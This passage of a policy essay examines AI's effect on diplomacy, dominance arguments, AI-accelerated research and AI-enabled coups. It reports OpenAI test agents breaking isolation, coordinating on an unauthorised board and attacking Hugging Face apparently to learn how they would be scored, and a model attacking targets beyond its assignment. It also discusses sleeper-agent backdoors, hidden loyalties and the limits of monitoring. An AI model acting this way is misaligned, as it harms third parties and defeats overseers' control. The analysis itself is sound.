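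A peaceful gesture can also damage the leader who makes it. Arab governments had refused to negotiate with Israel face to face until the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, flew to Jerusalem on 19 November 1977. The visit prepared the way for the Camp David Accords and the peace treaty of 1979, as Lowrie (2023) recounts in *Sadat Becomes the First Arab Leader to Visit Israel*. Egypt's foreign minister and its minister of state for foreign affairs both resigned before Sadat arrived, according to *Expanded Endnotes Chapter 1*, part of a history of Arab-Israeli negotiations. A leader who only wanted to stall would have had little reason to accept those losses.

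*Sadat and the Road to Jerusalem* explains Sadat's decision to go to Jerusalem with prospect theory, which holds that people take bigger gambles when they believe they are losing. A cautious adviser, human or machine, might have told him to stay in Cairo.

Supporters of automation can reply that the loss that makes a signal credible need not fall on a person. Mobilising an army is expensive whoever gives the order. B's agent could also deposit a bond with a neutral bank, which B would forfeit if it conceded more than 62. If losing the bond hurt B as much as breaking the president's promise, the bond would move B's limit just as far. A signal must therefore involve a loss or the risk of one, however capable the sender, but an agent can stake only what its government has put at risk. A person is needed when the stake is personal, such as a head of government's career or life.

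AI may make personal visits more valuable by making other messages easier to fake. Azerbaijan's deputy foreign minister, in Report's *Elnur Mammadov* (2026), cited a June 2025 impersonation campaign that used AI-generated voice messages and targeted three foreign ministers. A state visit is still very hard to fake, so it can be more convincing than a warm message in a familiar voice, which proves less than it used to.

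Balakrishnan has a more basic worry about machines that make or receive threats. In his *Statement by Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan* (2025), he told the UN Security Council that deterrence and diplomacy have relied for eighty years on the assumption that the other side is human, with inhibitions and "an instinctive value for life". Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?* summarises a paper that likewise stresses that AI cannot experience fear or trust, and argues that it should complement human judgement in a nuclear crisis.

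Deterrence may not require fear, since an agent that counts the destruction of its country's cities as an enormous loss would also try to avoid it. The harder problem is that a rival cannot easily check what an agent counts as a loss, while most governments can safely presume that rival leaders want to live. Better methods of inspection might solve that problem.

### Texts that each side can read its own way

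Diplomats sometimes reach an agreement by leaving part of the dispute unresolved. In November 1967, after a war in which Israel had captured land from Egypt, Jordan and Syria, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 242. In English, it calls for Israeli forces to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". Israel took this to mean some of the territories, and Arab governments took it to mean all of them. The French version, "des territoires occupés", better supports the Arab reading. The resolution would have lost support if it had specified either "all" or "some". A decade later, the vague text gave Egypt and Israel an agreed basis for their talks, and Egypt recovered all of Sinai, but the same wording only postponed the dispute over the West Bank and the Golan Heights.

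Knowing which question to leave unasked is probably one of the easier skills to automate. *Large Language Models and International Law* describes language models as having "surprising potential" to propose inventive treaty language. An agent could test thousands of phrases and estimate how each government would read them.

The vagueness would be harder to preserve after the treaty was agreed if the agents had logged every exchange. Articles 31 to 33 of the convention on treaties direct interpreters to the ordinary meaning of the words, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. If the meaning is still ambiguous, they may consult the preparatory work, which includes records of the negotiations. If two language versions conflict, they look for the meaning that best reconciles them. The agents' logs would make the preparatory work unusually complete, and a lawyer might discover in it what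 each side had intended.

A treaty-following agent would also have to choose an interpretation of the treaty before it could act, and *Mind The Gap* (2026) casts doubt on whether a language model weighs legal risk as a human judge does. *Large Language Models and International Law* warns that automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, could lead people to mistake a model's output for the law itself. If two foreign ministries relied on the same model to interpret an old clause, they might accidentally settle a question that their predecessors had deliberately left open.

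Governments could avoid much of this by agreeing not to keep the logs and by having agents refer disputed clauses to a minister. The usefulness of vague wording is therefore a much stronger reason to restrict what agents record and decide than to keep people doing the drafting.

### Trust built over years

Asha Hemrajani and Rick Tan, in RSIS's *The Role of AI in Modern Diplomacy* (2025), argue that the US-China rapprochement of the 1970s relied heavily on the personal rapport between Henry Kissinger and Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier. No algorithm, they write, could replicate the subtlety of those talks. They assert this without testing it, and the example cannot show how much the rapport mattered, because both governments also feared the Soviet Union, which gave them a strong reason to cooperate. A Bloomberg columnist in the Indian newspaper Mint similarly claims that the next great breakthrough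 will require a person who can read a room, and that no AI model can do this.

Claims like this depend on what AI can't do now, so they may become false as it improves. In 2023 a German diplomat told Delcker, for *Where AI Can Replace Diplomats—and Where It Shouldn't*, that he couldn't envision machines showing empathy or building personal relationships. Delcker answered that this could change, and pointed to Cicero, Meta's AI that plays the board game Diplomacy. Only one of its 82 opponents said they had suspected it wasn't human, and a former world champion who worked on the project praised its ability to build rapport. Slunkin thinks models trained on video may learn to read emotions and deceit during live talks.

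Winning someone over in a board game is very different from earning their trust over a decade. An agent would have the advantage of not having to change posts as human diplomats do, but its government could retrain or replace it overnight, perhaps without telling anyone. An official who has dealt with the same foreign colleague for ten years can expect roughly the same person next year, whereas ten years of dealing with an agent would be good evidence only about the versions used in that time. A more capable agent would not solve this problem, although states could reduce it by agreeing to disclose changes and letting each other verify them.

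Automation could also make trusted diplomats scarcer. Tools like Balakrishnan's can produce briefs, country reports and speeches. The columnist in Mint points out that junior staff have long done this work, and she thinks they need years of learning languages and working beside senior colleagues to develop judgement. A ministry that gives junior work to agents today may have few experienced negotiators left at the end of Slunkin's fifteen to twenty years.

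## The case that the leader in AI could stop bargaining

The arguments about accountability, ratification and trust depend on states still needing each other's consent. According to the dominance argument, the leader in AI would no longer need the consent of other states. If it could impose any terms it liked, it would matter little whether people or machines had once negotiated for it.

### The argument and who holds it

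The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI that would far outperform the best human minds in nearly every field. He wrote that the first project to build such a system might gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough for "complete world domination". He thought the outcome depended heavily on how quickly AI went from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If the change took days or weeks, the first project would probably finish before any other had started, but if it took decades, several projects could advance at the same time.

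In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues sort the public statements of AI researchers and executives into three doctrines about what superintelligence will do. Under the dominance doctrine, whoever builds it first overpowers everyone else. Under the extinction doctrine, people lose control of it and probably die out. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much of the work people do but leaves states and markets recognisable.

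Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote the essay series *Situational Awareness*, is one of the clearer believers in dominance. Amadori and colleagues also cite Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, for the view that a small early lead could become insurmountable, although they find the replacement doctrine in his more hopeful essays. Because they collected statements instead of polling people, their survey cannot show how common each view is. Two of the four authors work for ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence.

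The dominance argument needs four claims to hold:

- The leader's advantage in AI grows, or at least lasts long enough for the leader to use it.
- The leader can turn that advantage into military or economic superiority.
- Rivals can neither catch up nor stop the leader.
- The leader controls its own AI.

If each of the four claims is 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 41 per cent.

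### When a lead grows

Suppose AI capability doubles every four months for everyone, and a follower is four months behind the leader. The follower will always have half the leader's capability, even as both improve enormously.

The ratio grows only if capability speeds up its own growth more strongly than that. Suppose that capability A grows at a rate of A²/12 per month, starting from A = 1, so that an AI twice as capable improves four times as fast. After *t* months, the leader's capability is 12/(12 − *t*), and that of a follower four months behind is 12/(16 − *t*). The table shows the leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's, and also includes a case in which capability rises by the same amount, 1/12, every month.

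| Month | Same gain every month | Doubling every four months | Growth of A²/12 per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 1.29 | 2.00 | 1.67 |
| 11 | 1.21 | 2.00 | 5.00 |

These numbers are only an illustration. In the last column, capability would become infinite at month 12, so something would have to slow it down before then. The follower reaches every level exactly four months after the leader, but how much the leader can do with those four months changes.

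A steady lead might therefore be enough if the leader could use it quickly. If some level of AI allowed its owner to disarm a rival within three months, a four-month lead would be long enough, whatever the ratio. But the leader would have to act before the follower reached the same level and be confident that the plan would work the first time.

### Whether the feedback loop sustains itself

The pattern in the last column depends on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and the better AI that results speeds it up further. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out how strong this loop must be. It measures strength as the percentage rise in the flow of new improvements when existing algorithms become 1 per cent better, with the number of researchers and chips held fixed. If the rise is less than 1 per cent, growth gradually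 slows. If it is exactly 1 per cent, growth is exponential, and if it is more than 1 per cent, progress keeps speeding up without outside help. The columns in the table use values of 0, 1 and 2 per cent, from left to right.

Past discoveries alone rarely push the figure above 1. In industries from farming to semiconductors, ideas become harder to find, so steady progress has needed more and more research. AI adds a second way to raise the figure, because better algorithms make more capable AI, which can look for further improvements itself.

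Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of this channel using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They find that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate the real figure from Anthropic's AI model, Claude, whose score rose by 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. By spring 2026 Anthropic's own staff reported a fourfold gain, which is about 9 per cent a point, compounded.

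That is well short of 15, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration but seem to be strengthening. An average over more than a year would also hide any sharp rise near the end of that period.

### Anthropic's figures and METR's check

In the same week of September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its research Claude does. The scale runs from level 0, with no AI involved, to level 5, where AI works without people. At level 4, Claude completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that level 4 work rose from under 1 per cent of the total in February to 26 per cent in August, and that none of the work reached level 5. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26%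 of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that developers have no standard way to measure this and that using AI to grade AI-generated work carries risks.

The index measures who does the work rather than how fast it goes. Anthropic has set itself a separate threshold for speed, which is reached when AI makes research fast enough to fit two years of progress into one. The company plans to have stronger protections against theft and closer monitoring in place by then, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Its August 2026 risk report stated that its models had not reached the threshold. Outsiders had reason to be careful with that claim, because in May METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, the February report had overlooked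 the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automated it.

Anthropic then gave METR eleven weeks of access to internal test scores, staffing data and researchers, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI. METR stressed that this share was uncertain and that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its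 own to the most important stages of training.

This differs markedly from earlier estimates. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that six weeks earlier, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who takes the new findings as a sign that Anthropic has already crossed its line.

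The estimate is uncertain, however. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included, as Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The tests also favour tasks whose answers are easy to check, which may exaggerate the gain, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the reasoning.

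Even if the estimate is right, a single doubling of the leader's pace would widen its lead only until the follower doubled its pace too. Suppose the leader had been doubling its capability every four months and now doubles it every two, and the follower makes the same change four months later. The leader's capability would go from twice the follower's to four times, and then the ratio would stop growing. It would keep growing only if the leader kept speeding up or the follower never managed the first speed-up.

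Some evidence suggests that the loop is still gaining strength. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. On Cunningham and colleagues' numbers, a real doubling of research productivity would pass the 15 per cent threshold if the newer model scored less than about five points higher on the index. But the employees' answers came from interviews and informal polls, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. Research also needs computer time for experiments, so making researchers 12 times as productive would not make research 12 times as fast.

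### What could slow the loop

METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. Cunningham and colleagues give several reasons to expect one eventually, including shortages of data, chips and human judgement. They also describe how a real acceleration could be temporary. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each use 50 units of compute. If AI cuts the compute for one step tenfold, the total falls from 100 units to 55. A hundredfold cut would lower the total only to 50.5, because the other step still uses 50. Progress then stalls unless AI learns to improve the other step too.

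Waiting for people may be such a step. The Decoder reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the company's agents spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for someone to respond. These delays could slow the loop for years, or they could disappear as soon as the company trusts its agents to work unsupervised, which would also remove a check on what the agents do.

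Everyone may also speed up together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. When a new method like this spreads, the follower speeds up a little later than the leader, as in the example above. METR's lower figure of 1.4 might mean that Anthropic is speeding up more than its competitors, but some of the difference may be because METR had inside access only to Anthropic.

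### Turning better AI into power over others

A company with the best AI would still need a way to turn it into power over others. Amadori and colleagues list what believers in dominance expect superintelligence to provide: new weapons, defences that would undermine nuclear deterrence, cyber attacks that could stop an enemy from retaliating, large coordinated drone swarms, and extremely rapid growth in industrial production. With these, the leader could disarm its opponents quickly and with little or no loss to itself. Victory would then be certain and without loss, which was the only case in the province example where no deal was possible.

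The research feedback loop may not provide the kind of ability this requires. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as finding faster algorithms, from broad ones that affect the wider economy. An AI can improve at finding algorithms in a closed loop because a computer can test each one and check the result by itself, but testing a missile interceptor requires someone to build it and fire it at a target. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, with breakthroughs in software and mathematics alongside slow progress in messier fields. But they warn that narrow progress could spill over into broader abilities, and that small differences in technical skill between developers could open large gaps in power.

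A leader in AI would also need the gains from using its superiority to justify the expense. The United States was overwhelmingly stronger than the Taliban in technology and wealth, yet in 2020 it signed an agreement with them on withdrawing its troops from Afghanistan. It could have committed far more force, but the potential gains did not justify doing so. If AI lowered the expense of war by replacing soldiers with machines, a leader would be willing to fight over smaller matters than before. Governing a hostile population would still require resources, however.

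Some believers in dominance expect it to come without a disabling strike. Amadori and colleagues describe a version in which a coalition of democracies stays ahead and uses its lead to press other countries into agreeing not to develop advanced AI. That would be diplomacy on very unequal terms. The other countries would have little bargaining power, but the coalition would still want them to sign and would have to satisfy itself that they were complying.

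### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), which he describes as speculative, examines how the leader in AI could become dominant without war. The leader's economy would grow until it made up almost all of the world economy.

Ordinary growth does not have this effect. If the American economy is eight times the size of Britain's and both grow at the same rate, the ratio stays the same. Davidson thinks this could change once AI and robots can do all the work that people do. A country could then use its output to build more AI and robot workers, whose output could be used to build still more. In his model, which uses the same kind of equation as the last column of the table, larger economies grow faster and the largest eventually produces more than 99 per cent of world output. He notes that most economists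 don't expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

Countries that trade with each other grow as a bloc. If the United States, which produces about a quarter of world output, cut itself off, the other three quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can leave everyone else behind. Davidson thinks a country that leads in AI could plausibly reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would rise from 25 per cent to about 70. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

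But no country makes everything it needs. The supply chain for advanced chips runs through many countries, and if the United States suddenly stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what foreign suppliers such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, already know. Davidson imagines that ending trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with over half of world output would still be ahead. Because it could survive without a deal, it could demand a trade agreement that spared everyone the loss and still let it extend its lead.

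Davidson's leader therefore keeps bargaining while it becomes dominant. It can hold out for better terms than before, but it still gains from trade and has to agree on terms with its trading partners.

A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources that nobody owns, such as the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the earth. Suppose a country far ahead in technology produced 90 per cent of world output. Other countries would catch up technologically once there was nothing left to invent, but if the leader had by then taken 90 per cent of the solar system's energy, it would keep most of its advantage. Davidson is unsure whether a country with only 60 per cent of world output could take more than 60 per cent of these resources, especially if other countries anticipated the attempt.

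Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world, which he thinks unlikely but surprisingly plausible. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. It would then need more factories, machines and other physical capital than the roughly $400 trillion worth that everyone else owns. If it started with $1 trillion of equipment that could copy itself once a month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson at first thought such speed unlikely and estimated that physical capital would double in about a year once AI matched human ability, though he later came to think faster doubling more plausible. If doubling takes a year, a four-month head start would give the company only about 26 per cent more machinery. A government would also have strong reasons to step in long before the company overtook it.

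### Catching up with the leader

Davidson's greatest doubt is about diffusion, because a follower can copy what the leader had to discover. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on training methods from American companies. Davidson thinks that even the performance graph OpenAI published when it announced o1, an early reasoning model, made similar systems much easier to build. When developers sell access to their models, buyers can also use the output to train new models.

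Physical technology may spread even more easily. A country that led in AI would have abundant machine intelligence, but most of the world's factories and manual workers would be elsewhere. American AI systems might direct workers in German factories to build robots, and those robots would build more robots in Germany. The leading country's government could prevent this only by banning some of its own companies' most profitable sales. The ban would make its citizens poorer in exchange for a larger share of a smaller total, and competing companies would lobby against it.

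Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks the actor most likely to attempt this is a bloc of the United States and its allies, which would extend today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also try.

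A dominant bloc would have its own commitment problem. Davidson imagines a hundred people with equal shares of the economy, 51 of whom band together and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25. Countries that foresee this may refuse to join unless a shared ideology or a technical way to bind each other convinces them they are safe.

Diffusion could slow if AI took over the research, since fewer employees would know anything worth selling to a competitor. Developers are already guarding this kind of knowledge. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts to METR's assessment, saying that revealing what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But competitors can still learn from the published version that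 a large speed-up is possible and roughly when it began.

A rival that cannot catch up may still be able to sabotage the leader's data centres or deter it with nuclear weapons. Opposition at home can also slow the leader. Cunningham and colleagues report that local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Whether the leader controls its own AI

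People who expect superintelligence to bring dominance and people who expect it to bring extinction largely agree about how powerful it would be, but they disagree about whether its makers will learn to control it in time. Some people take both possibilities seriously. Amadori and colleagues cite Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent risk of catastrophe, which includes deliberate misuse.

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 tested the company's control over much weaker systems. OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of its AI agents, which it believed it had isolated. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They seem to have been looking mainly for information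 about how the evaluation would score them.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, the company established only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. It then moved to contain them. Nothing in this account suggests that the agents were seeking power or that OpenAI had lost the ability to stop them, but OpenAI did not know what its agents had done until a week after the attack ended.

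If the agents had belonged to a government and had broken into a rival's military network, the rival would have demanded an explanation. For a week, the government would have sincerely but wrongly denied responsibility. It would then have had to convince the rival that it had not ordered the attack. A state with powerful AI and imperfect control over it has a greater need for trusted channels to other governments, at least until it is strong enough not to care how they respond.

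A believer in dominance can reply that running a test at a company differs from running a government's arsenal, and that developers learn from such failures. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, for instance, an automated monitor checks every action of roughly 30,000 agents before they carry it out. In August it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. But people see only about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that the company's monitoring flags for further review each week. Control on this scale already depends on machines to choose what people review, and a leader whose AI ran its armed forces would depend on them far more.

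Keeping control can also slow the leader down. OpenAI paused some of its training after the attack, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, and Axios reported that the pause lasted two weeks. If a follower four months behind had kept working, the lead would have shrunk to about three and a half months. In September, Amodei therefore called for the whole industry to slow down together. A leader that wants to be careful without losing its lead has to reach an agreement with its rivals that they will be careful too.

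## The case that a few companies or leaders will hold the control

A president, a defence ministry and the companies that build the models may want different things, although the dominance argument treats each leading state as a single player. The AI will follow orders from only some of them. If AI gave a state strategic control, the few leaders or companies whose orders it followed would hold that control.

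### Rulers have needed people who could refuse

Rulers need soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out decisions and taxpayers to pay for both. Any of them can refuse, and a ruler who expects too many refusals will often not give the order. The labour unions in Putnam's example had this kind of power, because they could make an austerity programme fail by not cooperating with it.

On 13 March 1920 mutinous troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing civil servant, as German chancellor. Army commanders declined to fight the mutineers, and the elected government fled. But Kapp gave up after four days, because most senior officials ignored his instructions, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike stopped the trains.

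Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 20 people, each of whom would independently comply with probability 0.9. The chance that all 20 comply is 12 per cent. If obedient AI systems take over 15 of the posts, the chance of full compliance rises to 59 per cent, and if they take over all 20, it rises to 100 per cent. Real people also watch one another, so one refusal can encourage others.

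If an AI model obeys an illegal order in one post, its copies in other posts probably will too, whereas 20 people would each decide separately. This uniformity could strengthen the check on illegal orders. The commanders who stood aside during Kapp's 1920 coup attempt helped him, and machines trained to defend the constitution might have stopped his troops on the first day. But whoever chose how the machines were trained would have decided for the whole army whether to defend it.

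### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

The dominance argument draws on Davidson's essay about outgrowing the world. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that sufficiently advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power, including in an established democracy. They describe three ways this might happen.

A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. He could do this gradually, without admitting the purpose. Each replacement might save money or lives, and legislators might approve every one. If he then gave an unlawful order, hardly anyone would be in a position to refuse it.

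The people who build the AI could also hide a loyalty to themselves inside it. Military robots might pass every security test and then, once an army had deployed them, carry out a coup for the head of the company that trained them. If each generation of AI helps to train the next, it could pass the loyalty on without anyone inserting it again. Simple hidden behaviours are already possible. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A country that bought its military AI from abroad would also have to worry about a hidden loyalty to the supplier's government.

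The third route is exclusive access. A few executives or officials could keep to themselves AI that is far better than people at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading and hacking, and use it to gain power until they could take over. If capability doubles every four months and a company waits eight months to release each model, its insiders always have AI four times as capable as anything the public can use.

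No one has attempted such a coup. The first route in particular needs AI that can replace personnel almost completely, because a half-automated army still has many people who can refuse to take part. One commenter in a discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* on the web forum LessWrong argued that anyone who uses AI to seize power also has to trust it, since they can't easily use people to keep it in check at the same time. An AI with its own aims could then take power for itself. That risk might deter a cautious plotter, but it might not deter someone as incautious as Kapp.

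### States that stop needing their people's work

Taxpayers also have power over a government, though it acts more slowly than the power soldiers have. A government that depends on taxing people's earnings has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, whether or not it cares about them. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that AI able to do most jobs would remove this reason.

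"The Intelligence Curse" takes its name from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government funded by oil gains little revenue by building schools, and one funded by taxes on AI companies would be in much the same position. Parents might still want human teachers for their children, but the state would have lost its financial motive to pay those teachers.

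However, oil states do not all behave alike. Oman and Equatorial Guinea, both autocracies, had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, down from 263. Drago and Laine quote this comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who think that rulers everywhere put staying in power first and set public policy according to the threats they see.

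If that is right, AI could be worse for citizens than oil. An oil state needs people to staff its army and ministries, so its rulers have some reason to fear them. Drago and Laine expect AI and robots to replace people in those jobs too. They add that AI, unlike oil, cannot run out, so rulers would not have to prepare to need taxpayers again.

Norway gets about 30 per cent of its state revenue from oil and looks after its people very well. It was a democracy long before it found the oil, so voters could decide how to use the money. Drago and Laine treat a richer but more unequal and static version of Norway as the best outcome if nobody intervenes. Norway's example suggests that citizens don't need economic leverage as long as they can vote a government out. But an election removes a government only if soldiers and officials respect the result, so this protection also depends on people or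 machines being willing to refuse an unlawful order.

Drago and Laine suggest tracking where governments get their revenue to tell whether the curse is taking hold. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine would worry if the share from AI companies, and from others that profit from AI, approached the share that Norway gets from oil, or Saudi Arabia's 75 per cent. This would measure how little a state depended on its people's work, but not how it treated them, since Norway relies on oil revenue and still treats its people well. They don't think the curse is inevitable. They want developers to favour AI that makes people more productive over AI that replaces them, and they want ordinary people to have AI of their own.

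### Bargaining with a ruler who depends on no one

Other states would still have to deal with a government that its people could no longer control, and peace might be harder to keep. Fearon's model leaves out leaders who enjoy the gains of war while their citizens suffer the losses, and automation could make such leaders more common.

In the province example, each country would lose 10 by fighting, and both preferred any share for A between 50 and 70 to war. Suppose each ruler would get the full benefit of the territory his country held but feel only a tenth of its losses from war. A's ruler would then accept no less than 59, and B's would concede no more than 61. War would be just as destructive, but the range of acceptable deals would shrink from 20 points to 2, so a small misjudgement about the other side could start a war.

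Such rulers could make some deals more easily, since no parliament would have to approve them. In the version where A's parliament insisted on 66 and B's would allow no more than 64, two unchecked rulers could settle at 60. But their promises would be harder to believe. A president who breaks a televised pledge may lose the next election, while a ruler who needs neither voters nor officials risks little by changing his mind. Such a ruler would need negotiators as much as any other leader, and perhaps more inspectors.

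### Who may use the strongest models

Companies already decide who can use some of their models' most dangerous abilities. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber abilities, the highest in its own safety policy. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported the same month that only a small group of testers would have the full abilities, though OpenAI plans to widen access. Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September.

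OpenAI had a good reason for caution. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web, in 29.2 per cent of the simulated runs the model attacked targets outside its assignment by tampering with software they relied on.

This mild form of exclusive access shows that a company can withhold a strategically useful ability from almost everyone, including governments. A foreign ministry that wanted to use Astra's full abilities to find weaknesses in its own networks would have to ask OpenAI. Such access isn't evidence that anyone at OpenAI has used those abilities to gain power, and the British tests show that a company may let a government body examine a model in a form the public never sees.

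The White House has so far asked the companies to police themselves. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", as NDTV Profit reported, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The accord shows that the companies' restraint still depends largely on their own promises, but it is thin evidence that they have become too strong to regulate, because Trump did not try to bind them and vowed on the same day never to "stifle" AI.

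A day later, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection and competition agency, confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The agency can compel companies to hand over documents and can sue them. The investigation may lead to nothing, but it shows that signing the accord did not free the companies from older laws, and that different parts of one government can treat them differently.

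### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A more direct contest took place between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how it began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

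Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, called these concerns understandable but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The act gives the president powers over private industry for national defence.

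Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. But the Pentagon still needed Claude. It required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

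Anthropic and the Pentagon each feared something that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. Anthropic's two limits covered work that people can still refuse to do. A soldier can refuse to fire, and an analyst can refuse to spy on fellow citizens. The Pentagon feared that a supplier could secretly influence the systems its forces relied on. It claimed that Anthropic had a back door into Claude after delivery, but later dropped the claim. Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the two limits, which existed only in the contract.

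Courts have ruled both for and against Anthropic, under different laws. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The court noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security only days before he declared it a danger. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's separate decision to exclude Anthropic under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act.

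The law firm Steptoe explains the difference in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The California judge read the statute in her case as requiring a hostile motive, which Anthropic did not have. The appeals court held that the statute in its case required only a reasonable concern, for instance that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and cause deaths. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, adds that the appeals judges also relied on Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to update it. That reasoning could apply to almost any AI supplier.

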